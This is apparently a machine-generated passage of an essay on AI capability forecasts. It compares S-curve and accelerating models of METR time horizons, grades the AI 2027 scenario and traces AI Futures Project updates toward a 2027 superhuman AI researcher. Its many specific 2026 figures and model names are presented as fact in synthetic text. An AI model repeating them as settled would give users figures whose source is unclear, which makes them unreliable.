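A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. The single S-curve has its inflection point around June 2025, when the best horizons were about two hours, so it implies a ceiling of about four hours. METR's revised suite gave GPT-5 a horizon about one and a half times as long as the old suite did, which would raise the ceiling to about six hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but its interval began at five, below the raised ceiling. Claude Mythos Preview's interval began at 8.5 hours, above both ceilings, so the single S-curve was wrong within months.

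The two-part model allowed more growth, but the growth it predicted was too slow even before its plateau. It stayed close to METR's old line, so it implied a horizon of about four hours in April 2026, or six hours on the revised suite. Mythos Preview's interval is above both figures.

The S-shaped forecast's ceiling may also be too low. After the second inflection point in June 2026, reasoning and base capability could each add less than one more doubling of the horizon. It could therefore grow less than fourfold from about five hours, so the ceiling is below 20 hours, or about 30 on the revised suite. Astra's reported 40 hours exceeds that, although it was measured on a newer suite.

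Ge and colleagues presented their model as a plausible alternative rather than a firm forecast, and said a new breakthrough as large as reasoning would keep progress going. Adding a third factor that began to rise in 2026 could make their formula fit the new results. One candidate is AI assistance with research, which METR believes causes most of the current acceleration at Anthropic.

With that factor added, the theory's explanation would still hold, but its forecast would not. If each wave eventually adds six doublings, a new wave every three and a half years keeps the horizon doubling every seven months. The series of S-curves then looks like a straight line for as long as waves continue at that rate, and like an accelerating curve if they come more and more often. Predicting a plateau requires a reason to expect the waves to stop, a question Ge and colleagues left to others.

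They also proved a theorem about a simpler formula than the one they fitted. The simpler formula is a product of several S-curves, or waves, with evenly spaced inflection points. On a logarithmic scale, it rises fastest at the beginning and slows each time a wave matures. It can't speed up, so it can't explain the faster trend since 2024. The fitted formula allows for acceleration because its reasoning factor stays at 1 until reasoning models arrive.

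### How *AI 2027* scored

*AI 2027* is the accelerating forecast with the most detailed public record. Co-author Eli Lifland said in episode 50 of the AXRP podcast (2026) that its timeline was similar to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. No one expected every detail of the forecast to come true.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised the figure to 75%. In August, the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%. The scenario began in April 2025 and reached an automated coder at the start of 2027, 21 months later. At 75% of that pace, the milestone would take 28 months and arrive in mid-2027.

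The individual results varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The February grade also depended on how the results were averaged. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

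The grade for the forecast of METR's 80% time horizon depends on which version of the forecast is used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as on a central trajectory of the group's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph the group had published, which contained an error. The first figure is a fair test of the model, but the graph is what readers had seen, and it forecast faster progress than actually occurred.

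These grades are better evidence about the pace than about the acceleration. In the example at the start of this section, a straight and an accelerating curve differ by only 30% after a year. A scenario can therefore score well for its first year even if its later acceleration never happens. The forecasters also graded themselves. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models, points out that the field has few resolved forecasts and no independent validation of its influential models.

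### How the forecasts moved

In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Impressed by Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one.

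In a simplified calculation, one working year is 10.7 doublings from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 70 minutes. If every doubling takes four months, the horizon reaches one working year in September 2029. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, it does so in May 2028, 16 months earlier and close to Kokotajlo's median. Requiring three working years instead of one delays the accelerating forecast by only two months, so the assumed acceleration affects the date far more than the required horizon does.

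By August, the AI Futures Project saw serious weaknesses in using time horizons this way. It wasn't clear how long a horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and experts disagreed strongly about how fast doubling times would shorten. The group therefore added forecasts based on AI company revenue and on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

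The uplift method assumes that the excess of uplift over 1 doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo estimated that current uplift was 2, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would need an uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the coder would arrive in about May 2028. If current uplift is 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest possible value, the same method gives 2030.

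This method depends less on the curve's shape because only a few doublings remain. Its weakness is the starting value, which comes partly from staff surveys. Kokotajlo found it encouraging that horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates. But the same people chose the parameters for all three, and the group said it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent results.

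### The November 2026 revision

Five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) again moved its forecasts earlier. All of its forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI.

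They calculate that METR's estimates imply AI is progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. Their accelerating model had therefore underestimated how soon feedback would speed up progress. The table shows the dates from their new methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
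|---|---|
| Recent progress in research judgement, continued at the same pace | July or September 2027 |
| Staff-reported labour uplift, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's automation levels, extended | Late 2027 |
| Research uplift per index point, extended | July or December 2027 |
| The August model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

The first three methods assume no further acceleration from automation. Most of the case for 2027 therefore comes from extending recent trends at their faster rates, and readers can accept much of it without believing in an intelligence explosion. All the methods rely heavily on evidence from Anthropic, so their agreement doesn't show that the field as a whole is moving this fast.

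The February date is the least reliable. It comes from runs that had been very unlikely under the model, and it depends on treating 1.7 as an exact measurement. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for Anthropic's overall pace would imply an AI contribution of between 1.24 and 2.6.

A forecaster could instead weight the estimate against the earlier model, as with Opus 4.6. If the model's median for November had been 1.25, with a 4% chance of at least 1.7, and we treat METR's range as a 90% interval, combining the two on a logarithmic scale gives a speedup of about 1.4. Lifland and colleagues had reason to give the old model less weight than this because they had come to think it was wrong, though they had not yet settled on why.

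Zvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also asked why forecasters needed METR's report to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their internal progress. Naam's figures for real research work suggest slower progress. If no company has a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, every method in the table except the uplift extrapolation will have predicted one too early.
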